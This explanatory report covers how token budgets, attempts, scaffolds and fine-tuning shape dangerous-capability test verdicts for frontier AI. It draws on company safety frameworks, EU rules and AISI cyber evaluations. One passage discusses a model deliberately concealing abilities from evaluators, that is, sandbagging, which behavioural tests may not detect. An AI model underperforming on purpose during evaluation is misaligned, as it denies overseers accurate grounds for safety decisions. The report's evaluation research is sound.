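# How model size, test resources and elicitation effort change the verdict of dangerous-capability tests

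## What a dangerous-capability threshold is and why its test can mislead

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether an AI model has abilities that would let it, or a person using it, cause large-scale harm. These abilities include attacking computer systems, giving practical help with biological or chemical weapons, and automating AI research. Developers test their own models before release, and some governments have gained access to do so too. If a model scores high, its developer may have to add safeguards, limit who has access, or stop training.

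The capability threshold is the level of hazardous ability at which a developer or regulator requires those steps. The case for basing the threshold on ability instead of risk is largely practical. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that evaluators can measure what a model can do more easily than they can estimate the harm it will cause. Ability is still an "imperfect proxy for risk", because the harm also depends on who gets access to the model and what obstacles they face.

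### From a feared harm to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, covers every step from identifying a harm to making that decision. It first defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In biology and chemistry, the fear is that terrorist attacks with known agents will become more likely and more frequent. OpenAI turns this fear into a capability threshold through a threat model, an account of who would do the harm, how, and with what help. A model reaches High, the lower threshold in this area, if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered them.

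Evaluators can't directly test whether a model would help novices build a weapon, because they would have to let the novices build one. They instead use proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous one. OpenAI's proxy tasks include questions about obtaining sensitive information at five stages of making a biological threat, and about troubleshooting the laboratory work. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that it treats as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. OpenAI calls this score an "indicative threshold"; a plainer name is trigger score. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper study. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

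The trigger score is a number on a test, while the capability threshold describes what a model could do in the world. A model can reach either without the other, and the people who set the trigger score have to guess how the two correspond.

The details of OpenAI's policy may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it. But OpenAI still supports the basic design. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

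Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend starting from the decision and working towards the test. In their running example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries that software developers who work at critical infrastructure sites and have no security training might misuse it. The test can leave out general programming skill and scouting the target from outside, because these insiders can already program and are already inside. They lack the ability to move from one machine to others across the network while running malicious code, so a possible threshold is the ability to generate code that does this with a high probability of escaping standard security products. The tests would be different if the official were worried about outsiders.

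Proxy tasks are the least reliable part of this chain. Gekker and colleagues describe a task in which a model receives program code with a security flaw and must use the flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. If the task was in the model's training data, the model may simply recall the answer. If the model can search the internet, it may find a published description of the flaw, so a success is evidence that it can use known flaws but not that it can find new ones. Blocking internet access prevents this but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers are online. The score can therefore measure three different abilities, depending on the model's training data and internet access, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

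Errors in either direction cause harm. A test that misses a dangerous ability may lead to the release of a dangerous model. A test that is too strict holds back useful models for no benefit. Gekker and colleagues point out that it can also reduce the trust evaluators will need when a real danger appears.

### What a test supplies

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Reading the task, reasoning about it, typing a command and reading the computer's reply all use tokens. The token budget is the total number a model may use on one attempt at a task. When the budget runs out, the attempt ends and the scorer records a failure, however close the model was to the answer.

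An attempt is one run at a task from the beginning. Models usually generate text partly at random, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. Evaluators may allow one attempt or many.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A model can write a program on its own, but it needs a scaffold to run the program, read the error message and fix its mistake. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples after the main training. It can make a model better at one kind of task, and it can also remove the model's habit of refusing harmful requests, which would otherwise look like inability in a test.

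Elicitation is all the work evaluators do after training to bring out what a model can do, including prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. The dose is the amount of a resource that evaluators supply in a test, such as ten million tokens, five attempts or a given quantity of fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning involves both, because choosing to use it is part of elicitation and the quantity used is a dose.

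OpenAI designs its tests to measure what the adversary in its threat model could get the model to do. It therefore tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If the company plans to publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, its testers should also fine-tune the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can do so.

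### The score and the verdict

A test score is therefore a function of at least three things:

S(model, dose, elicitation)

With T for the trigger score, the verdict is a comparison. The model crosses if

S(model, dose, elicitation) ≥ T

and otherwise it does not. Reports often shorten this to "the model scored 42%", which drops two of the three arguments. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, puts the objection bluntly: without its elicitation conditions, a statement about a model's abilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

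An invented example shows how much the omission can matter. Models A and B have the same scaffold and prompts, the trigger score is 50%, and the models' scores are assumed to be exact.

| Invented example, T = 50% | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 42% (does not cross) | 57% (crosses) |
| Model B | 40% (does not cross) | 55% (crosses) |

A is slightly the stronger model at both budgets. Suppose one developer tests A with 1 million tokens and another tests B with 10 million. A scores 42%, so its developer releases it without further safeguards. B scores 55%, which triggers them. Only the weaker model has crossed the threshold, although neither developer made an arithmetic mistake or broke its own rules. B scores 13 points higher because the larger budget adds 15 points to its score, which more than offsets the 2 points by which it trails A at the same budget.

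When both models get the same number of tokens, A scores above B again, but the verdict still depends on the budget. Neither model crosses the 50% threshold at 1 million tokens, and both do at 10 million. If each score rises by the same amount every time the budget doubles, so that a tenfold increase adds 15 points, A reaches 50% at about 3.4 million tokens and B at about 4.6 million. Between those two budgets, only A crosses. B never crosses alone at any shared budget, so the result of the mismatched test comes from the unequal budgets.

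The choice of budget has to be based on the threat model, which describes who the attackers are and what resources they have, because it can't be determined from the scores. Someone who expects attackers to use 1 million tokens on a task has reason to pass both models, while someone who expects them to use 10 million has reason to stop both. How steeply real scores rise with the budget is an empirical question.

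Better elicitation can also change the verdict when the budget is fixed. Suppose that A's scaffold had been cutting off long outputs, so the model never saw the end of its own error messages. An engineer fixes the fault, and A's score at 1 million tokens rises from 42% to 51%, which puts it over the threshold. The first test therefore had an elicitation gap (the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would have produced) of at least 9 points. The gap could be larger, because nobody knows whether an even better scaffold exists.

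### Sampling error is a separate problem

Scores also vary by chance. A test contains a limited number of tasks, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different result. The same model can also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a model's true success rate is p and the test has n independent tasks, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For model A, with a true rate of 42% at 1 million tokens, that is about 5 percentage points on a test of 100 tasks. Scores from 32% to 52% would be unremarkable, so A could cross the trigger score by luck. The 2-point difference between A and B would be too small to distinguish from chance.

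More tasks narrow this range, to roughly 37% to 47% with 400 tasks and 41% to 43% with 10,000. But the range stays centred on 42%, A's score at 1 million tokens with the scaffold it was given. Adding tasks at that budget will not move the estimate towards 57%. A narrow error bar can thus give false comfort, because it describes only the precision of the measurement under one set of conditions.

Model size, test resources and elicitation all affect scores systematically, and each must be handled differently. A larger model, trained with more computing power, will usually score higher than a smaller one under equal conditions, and the test should detect that difference. The evaluator chooses the test resources. The quality of elicitation depends on the evaluator's skill, time and money, and is the hardest of the three to quantify. When two published scores come from tests that differ in all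 three, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference in scores is due to the models.

### What a success shows and what a failure leaves open

Let S* be the highest score that a model would reach with any dose and any elicitation within the adversary's means. If the test stayed within those means, the measured score S can't exceed S*, apart from sampling error. One result of S ≥ T under these conditions is therefore enough to show that S* ≥ T. If S < T, however, S* may still be at or above T, because the test may have used too small a dose or too little elicitation to show it.

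A success shows that the model can do the task in the test, provided that it did not merely remember the answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that little can be inferred from a completed task about when a system will attempt it, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment allows harm to follow. A doubtful failure is not evidence of danger either. According to the same paper, gaps in a test create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden ability exists.

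Safety decisions nevertheless rely on test failures. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the unspoken premise that a model is unlikely to be dangerous if evaluators cannot get it to perform well on the proxy tasks. This premise holds only if any model able to do the dangerous thing can also do the proxy task, so that no route to the harm bypasses it. The failure must also reflect real inability, which requires adequate elicitation.

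Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators may be able to justify the second condition when the concern is misuse by people. Evaluators have better tools than the public, because they can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable argument when the concern is a model acting on its own, because the test would then have to come close to the true limit of the model's abilities.

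METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from an organisation that specialises in testing AI models, shows how much work it takes to establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer who follows it identifies tasks that are prerequisites for the ability, then shows that its model "robustly" cannot do them. One failed run is not enough, because the model must still fail after the kind of effort that a malicious actor with the full weights and code might make. That effort includes fine-tuning on harmful tasks, the best prompts and scaffolds, several copies of the model working together, and any tools that raise the odds of success. The developer also repeats the exercise at least every six months, since better techniques can raise the score of a model whose weights have not changed. OpenAI likewise treats the result of any single round of elicitation as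 a lower bound on ability.

All of this assumes that the model is trying. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that behavioural tests give no upper bound on ability unless the tested model cooperates. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability. The paper concludes that harder elicitation does not help against such a model, though a more discerning evaluator can. The result is conditional, since exhaustive probing would expose a model that misses some of those distinctions. More tokens help a model that ran out of them, but they do not reveal what a model is concealing.

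In practice, evaluators often reach a verdict between "yes" and "no". On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had yet to release, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Because of this uncertainty, OpenAI immediately tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model meets the threshold. The report explains that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The threshold specifies the kind of target and how little human direction the model may have, but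 it doesn't set a number of tokens or attempts.

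## Stating the threshold and the resources the test should assume

Even when a threshold doesn't specify resources, evaluators have to test a particular version of the model with a definite number of tokens and set of tools. To choose these well, they first need to write down who the user they are worried about is and what resources that user could have.

The threat model should state both the threshold and the resources the test assumes. According to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, analysts build a threat model by starting with broad kinds of catastrophe, narrowing them to specific outcomes, and asking how various actors could use an AI model to cause them.

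The actor is usually an outsider, but for thresholds on automating AI research it is the developer. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that its threshold means doubling the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. A company attempting that would use its own computing budget, so the test should assume very large resources. If the concern is that a model will act on its own, its resources are whatever the developer has connected it to, and these grow over time. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company keeps models off the live internet during training and gives them broader access once employees, and later the public, begin to use them.

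### What "help to a novice" leaves out

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a consensus threshold for biology, which a model crosses if its guidance meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled actors have needed to create a biological threat. It doesn't quantify any of these. The wording covers both a novice with $100 and a weekend and a novice with $20,000 and a year. The same model might be useless to the first but help the second create a threat, so two evaluators could apply the same threshold and reach opposite verdicts.

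A usable threshold has to specify the user's money, time, skill, tools and access to the model's weights. Money determines how many tokens and attempts the user can buy. Time limits how many of those they can use and whether they can learn from failures. Skill matters because a trained person notices when a model is wrong and redirects it, while a beginner may follow the error for days. Tools include the scaffold, and a user with little money may still have a good one because programmers publish theirs for free. A user who has the weights can fine-tune the model and doesn't depend on an account that the developer can close.

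Some obstacles lie outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information may not be enough for someone who has no laboratory or can't get dangerous materials. It therefore recommends using its threshold mainly to decide whether to investigate further or add safeguards.

"Help" also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, whereas Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) compares it with the tools and information available now, including models whose weights anyone can download. If a strong open model already exists, a new model of equal strength adds little by Microsoft's standard but a great deal by OpenAI's, so the two companies could run identical tests and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

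Microsoft describes its actors mostly by skill. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it gives meaningful help to someone of low to medium skill in carrying out highly disruptive attacks. It reaches Critical if it either helps a low-skilled actor find and exploit major vulnerabilities or enables a well-resourced expert to carry out new and effective strategies against hardened targets. These two actors are so different that a test built for one would be wrong for the other. Microsoft also doesn't say how much money makes an actor well-resourced.

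Anthropic refers to resources more often, but it also gives no sums. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes one set of safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, as a defence against actors with "relatively modest resources and expertise". In March 2025, Anthropic added a separate threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes.

Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, specifies the attacker's skill, time and computing budget in its threshold for cyberattacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which graded the policies of twelve companies, quotes it. One of the threshold's conditions is that a malicious person with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power would have a substantial chance of breaking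 critical infrastructure. Magic doesn't specify the tools, the access to weights or how large a "substantial" chance is.

Magic's trigger score uses none of this detail. The company committed to starting its dangerous-capability tests once a model exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of problems from competitive programming websites, or reached undisclosed scores on private benchmarks. For comparison, Magic lists other companies' models' scores with one attempt per problem. Stelling and colleagues object that Magic gives no reason for choosing LiveCodeBench, which makes the choice seem arbitrary. A model could score below 50% with one attempt per problem and still be dangerous when used by someone with three months and $1 million. Unless the model reached the required score on a private benchmark, Magic would never run the tests that might reveal the danger.

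### What companies and the EU require

Company policies commonly include a promise about elicitation, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes as an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate a model's full capabilities. Taken literally, this promise favours the largest test evaluators can run, whoever the attacker is.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific. Its definition of "model elicitation" covers extra computing power during the test as well as scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning. Appendix 3.2 requires developers to match both the elicitation that misuse actors in a risk scenario could carry out and the model's expected use, including its tools. A developer that sells a model as a coding agent must therefore test it with a coding agent's tools,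 even if the attacker in the scenario would have only a chat window.

Microsoft says the resources for elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors" in its threat models. Evaluators can therefore use fewer resources than an attacker could and estimate what the rest would add. Microsoft's methods include fine-tuning, optimising the prompts, having several agents work together, and connecting the model to whichever tools raise its performance most.

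Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 75% on this point, based on the 2025 version of its framework, which contained almost the same sentence. Their criterion asks companies to justify why their elicitation puts an upper bound on what threat actors could get from the model with the resources and methods available to them. Microsoft scored well for connecting its elicitation to threat actors and listing techniques, but lost marks for not stating what resources it assumes those actors have or how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning. Anthropic also received 75%, and OpenAI received 90% for describing several strategies with nuance and expertise. Five companies received zero because their policies showed no awareness that elicitation should match the threat actors.

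Those grades are for written commitments, and scoring them takes judgement. Companies can also fall short of such commitments in practice. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which evaluators collect several answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, which makes the model reason in steps before answering. Anthropic thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low, and it began to track such gaps. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. However, a longer interval also leaves more time for new techniques to appear before anyone tries them on the model.

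Several of these texts have changed since Stelling and colleagues graded them. Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by May, so its 75% applies to an earlier version. Version 3.0 introduced reports that quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to follow the threat model more closely.

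OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has been in its second version since April 2025. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on compliance with EU and Californian rules, in which it called the framework the foundation of its approach. The company said in August that it was rewriting the framework. It was still using the framework's Critical level on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

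The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses a different reference point, the systems people are likely to build with a model. Its evaluators try to equip the model with scaffolds and other additions so that they assess those systems as well as the model itself. This standard can be weaker than matching a determined attacker, who may build something unusual.

Vague wording may also make a framework harder to enforce by law. A Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to match attackers' resources if it never wrote down what those resources were.

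### Maximum or realistic elicitation

Some evaluators want every test to use the most elicitation possible. Well-funded attackers exist, and Anthropic wrote its threshold for state programmes with them in mind. In cybersecurity, only one group may need to pay to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, because others can then copy the program for almost nothing.

Token prices also fall. If they halve every h months, a fixed budget buys k times as many tokens after h × log₂(k) months. An attack that needs $10,000 of tokens today would need $1,000 of tokens in about 40 months if prices halve every year, or in about 13 months if they halve every four months. Falling prices matter most for models with public weights, because their developers can't withdraw them.

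Retesting could account for falling token prices, but only if a price drop triggers a new test. In its 2025 framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, Microsoft promised a deep assessment at least every six months. Since February 2026, it has promised to repeat that assessment when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially. Its examples of such changes include users gaining the ability to fine-tune the model, but not tokens becoming cheaper. Microsoft still screens its models every six months, but with benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering.

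The opposing view is that testing with unrealistic budgets triggers safeguards for abilities that few people could use, and that these safeguards burden everyone who would have used the model for something harmless. A group that can spend $1 million on tokens can also hire experts instead, so its success with the model may be weak evidence of what the model added. And if every new model crosses the threshold at the largest budget, the test no longer helps anyone decide which models need more protection.

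OpenAI told CNA that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classified as high severity. This is good evidence of what professionals can do with the model, but not of how an untrained person with a small budget would fare.

The disagreement comes down to how much harm each group of actors would add. For each group, this is roughly

number of actors × increase in each actor's chance of success × damage per success

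Suppose 10,000 people have $1,000 each, and a model raises each person's chance of a successful attack by 0.1 percentage points. That adds 10 expected attacks. Suppose also that ten groups have $1 million each, and the model raises each group's chance by 20 percentage points. That adds 2. If each attack by a group does ten times as much damage as one by an individual, the groups account for twice as much added harm as the individuals. If the damage is equal, they account for a fifth as much. Evaluators rarely have good estimates of these quantities, but the calculation gives no reason to ignore either group in advance.

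Part of the dispute also comes from treating dose and elicitation as one thing. A small budget justifies limiting tokens and attempts, but it doesn't justify a clumsy prompt or a faulty scaffold, since the attacker may download a good one. A realistic test should limit the dose to what the attacker can afford and elicit as well as possible within that limit, excluding only methods that require money, skill or model weights the attacker doesn't have.

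### One cyber threshold for two actors

A threshold might be "significant help in attacking well-protected software". The table lists the assumptions it could make for a lone user and for a funded team. The team's $1 million and three months come from Magic's threshold, and the other entries are invented.

| | Lone user | Funded team |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Can program, no security training | Security experts |
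| Total budget | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Time | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| Scaffold | Public | Custom-built |
| Access to weights | No | Yes, through theft |
| Spending on fine-tuning | None | $200,000 |
| Left for tokens | $1,000 | $800,000 |
| Tokens at $5 per million | 200 million | 160 billion |
| Possible use | 20 attempts of 10 million tokens | 1,600 attempts of 100 million tokens |

The price of $5 per million tokens is an average. Suppose a provider charges $3 per million tokens that the model reads and $15 per million that it writes. If the model reads five tokens for each one it writes, the average is (5 × $3 + 1 × $15) / 6 = $5. A different ratio would change the number of tokens in the table, so evaluators need to state the ratio as well as the prices. The example assumes that the team, which runs stolen weights on rented computers, pays the same per token.

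The threshold for the lone user could now be that the model gives a person who can program but has no security training at least a 50% chance of finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a well-protected system, up from less than 10% without the model. The person would have $1,000, two weeks, a public scaffold and ordinary paid access. The team's threshold would keep the same target and percentages but use the team's own resources. Experts might well have more than a 10% chance without the model. Its help would then not count as significant under this definition, however well the team did with it, and a developer still worried about such teams would need to define significant help differently, perhaps by the time or money saved.

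The time limit and the budget also have to be compatible. The lone user would need to process about 165 tokens a second to use the whole budget in two weeks. The team would need to process more than 20,000 a second, day and night, so it would have to run many copies of the model at once. If the team doesn't have the weights, the provider's rate limit might restrict it more than the budget does.

Testing the lone user's full budget on 100 tasks would cost $100,000. Testing the team's full budget on the same number of tasks would cost $80 million in tokens alone. Evaluators are unlikely to pay that, so Microsoft's word "extrapolated" is important. If they spend $1,000 per task and extrapolate to $800,000, they are estimating the effect of nearly ten doublings of the budget. They would also have to account for the team's better scaffold and fine-tuning, preferably by testing both directly at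 the smaller budget.

### Reporting a result for each actor

A possible compromise is to report both results. Suppose the trigger score is 50%, and the model scores 20% with the lone user's resources and an estimated 60% with the team's. On these figures, the model crosses the threshold only with the team's resources. The developer can therefore choose safeguards against well-resourced attackers, such as protecting the weights more strongly, investigating accounts that spend heavily, and restricting the most dangerous uses to vetted customers. If the lone user's score were 55%, these measures would not be enough, because anyone with an ordinary account could be the attacker.

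Microsoft already adjusts its security to the attacker in a similar way. It protects models at its High level against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, and gives models at its Critical level its strongest safeguards. The list of actors can also depend on who has access to the model. CNA reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of vetted customers. The main concerns therefore become theft, insiders, and customers who misuse their access or lose control of their accounts.

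The two scores alone don't show whether the 40-point gap comes from budget or elicitation, because the actors in the example differ in both. A further test with the lone user's budget and the team's scaffold would help separate the two. If the score rose from 20% to 50%, a leak of the scaffold could suddenly put the lone user over the threshold, even with no change in prices or the model.

A developer could also point to whichever score suits it, so it should decide before the test what it will do if only the funded team's score crosses the threshold. Stelling and colleagues offer a useful principle in their criticism of Magic: the maximum risk a company accepts in a given area should be the same whether a student or an expert causes the harm. Thresholds can still differ by actor, but each has to correspond to the same limit on risk.

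The lower score can also become outdated. If the price halves to $2.50 per million tokens, the lone user's $1,000 buys 400 million tokens instead of 200 million, so the report should give the token price it assumed and the date. A plan to publish the weights matters even more, because a lone user who can't fine-tune the model could download a version that someone else has fine-tuned and shared. In that case, even the low-budget test should include fine-tuning.

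## Setting the token budget and the number of attempts

In the example of the lone user, $1,000 buys 200 million tokens. The user could divide them into 20 attempts of 10 million tokens or two attempts of 100 million. Some tasks need the longer attempts, while many short ones work better on others, so evaluators have to set both the length and the number of attempts. Much of the evidence on how these choices affect scores comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

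### How scores rise with the budget

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, usually far more than published tests allow. Their main experiment covered three generations of Anthropic's Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models took five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks:

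- TerminalBench: work at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro: changes to real software
- FrontierMath: expert-level mathematics
- Humanity's Last Exam: specialist questions from many fields
- HealthBench: medical conversations, of which the study used the hard subset

The researchers added existing AISI data from two cyber tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network. Twelve models took at least one of the seven tests.

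A large budget is useful only if the model can keep working. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so whenever an attempt's working text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary, a technique called context compaction. In the main experiment, the model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts it was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that its answer had been saved. A second model ended the attempt if three answers in a row were equivalent. Each model made five attempts at every task under each kind of feedback. All the models used the same simple scaffold, so a better one might raise the scores further.

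The result is a capability curve, which plots the score against the dose instead of giving one score at one dose. Evaluators don't need a separate test for every point on it. They can let each attempt run to the largest budget and note how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. If there are N attempts, the score at budget t is

S(t) = (number of attempts with a correct answer by token t) / N

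This shortcut assumes the model would have worked the same way under a smaller limit, but a model that knows its budget might hurry. The curve also can't fall, because a solved task counts as solved even if the model later replaces the right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

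The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the top of each benchmark's usual range to the largest budget in the study. The last column shows this gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
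| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench gained almost as much as FrontierMath. Its total gain looks small, but its budget rose by only 37%. HealthBench barely improved despite a more than 600-fold increase in budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, since McFadyen and colleagues report it as 11.7 ± 11.0 points and used only 12 problems, so each problem is worth 8 points. Some newer models may also have seen those problems in training.

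Differences in the starting budget also explain an apparent conflict between two AISI publications. *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same benchmarks because they started from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, when the models had already made most of their progress. AISI doesn't specify whether the 25% is a relative increase or a number of percentage points. A score of 40% would rise to 50% if the increase is relative and to 65% if it is in points.

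Readers can resolve such conflicts only if they know the budgets. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget.

### Checking whether the curve has flattened

If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

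Here y(cap) is the score at the largest budget and y(cap/2) is the score at half of it. Dividing by log₁₀(2) (about 0.301) converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase in budget. If a model scores 62% at the cap and 59% at half the cap, g is 3/0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the curve is still rising.

McFadyen and colleagues say that a curve has reached a plateau if g is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. This cut-off is strict. In a test with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, 0.3 points is one and a half successes, so two late successes are enough to classify the curve as rising. It helps to report the number of late successes alongside g.

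By this measure, all six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at the cap, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks and three of the five on The Last Ones. On HealthBench, every model plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results on the other three benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while most of the later ones continued to improve.

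A plateau doesn't always mean that a model has reached its limit. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, between 92% and 100% of the attempts without feedback ended because the model kept repeating its answer, not because it ran out of tokens. A larger budget can't change the outcome of such an attempt, but a different prompt or feedback might. Even a real limit can be hard to interpret. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that a model that stalls in a long simulated attack may lack the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

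Some evidence suggests that raising the budget eventually becomes wasteful. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) plotted models' benchmark scores against the tokens they used and found diminishing returns and an eventual plateau among models from every release period. This is weak evidence about long cyber tasks, because the analysis compares different models instead of testing each at several budgets, and many of its benchmarks consist of questions and answers. Ruiloba Portilla also found that the largest useful budget has generally grown over time, so a budget that was ample for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

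Scores can also keep rising steadily despite diminishing returns. If every doubling of the token budget adds 3 points, going from 1 million to 2 million tokens requires 1 million more tokens, while the same gain from 50 million to 100 million requires 50 million more. An attacker who can afford those tokens still gets the 3 points.

### Larger budgets in cyber tests

AISI says that until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed the results of cyber tests, because models got stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that newer models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In AISI's tests, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. About 8% of the tasks took models between 10 million and 50 million tokens to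 solve.

AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to change a verdict. AISI cautions that it had too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely and couldn't fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

AISI also estimates time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At an 80% success rate, AISI estimates that the most capable models have a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer required stronger safeguards for models that can do a full working day of an expert's hacking, these models would cross the threshold only at the larger budget.

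The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite in May took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has added longer tasks, the estimate extends a fitted curve beyond the longest task. In May, AISI considered it impossible to calculate a horizon without the 2.5-million-token cap, because models without the cap succeeded at almost every task.

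The research firm Lyptus found a similar pattern in a separate study. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that two leading models had a 50% horizon of about three hours with 2 million tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a secondary summary, adds that one model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus repeated the tasks the model had failed with a budget of 10 million tokens. Part of that increase may have come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens.

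The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models from the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every four months at the smaller budget, they would double every two and a half months at the larger one. A developer that planned its next round of tests around the slower trend could test too late.

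AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token cap to track progress, because it makes new results comparable with old ones and keeps scores from reaching 100%. A small budget can also be enough to rank models. AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per attempt. But a budget that ranks models correctly may still be too small to show whether any of them is dangerous.

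The Last Ones is the clearest example of a test that needs a minimum token budget. The model starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over and steal protected data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. No model AISI tested finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a cap of 10 million would have led to no completions.

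In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first completions. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens, and its average progress was still rising at that limit. A later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that this version's average progress had levelled off by 100 million tokens, with most of the steps complete.

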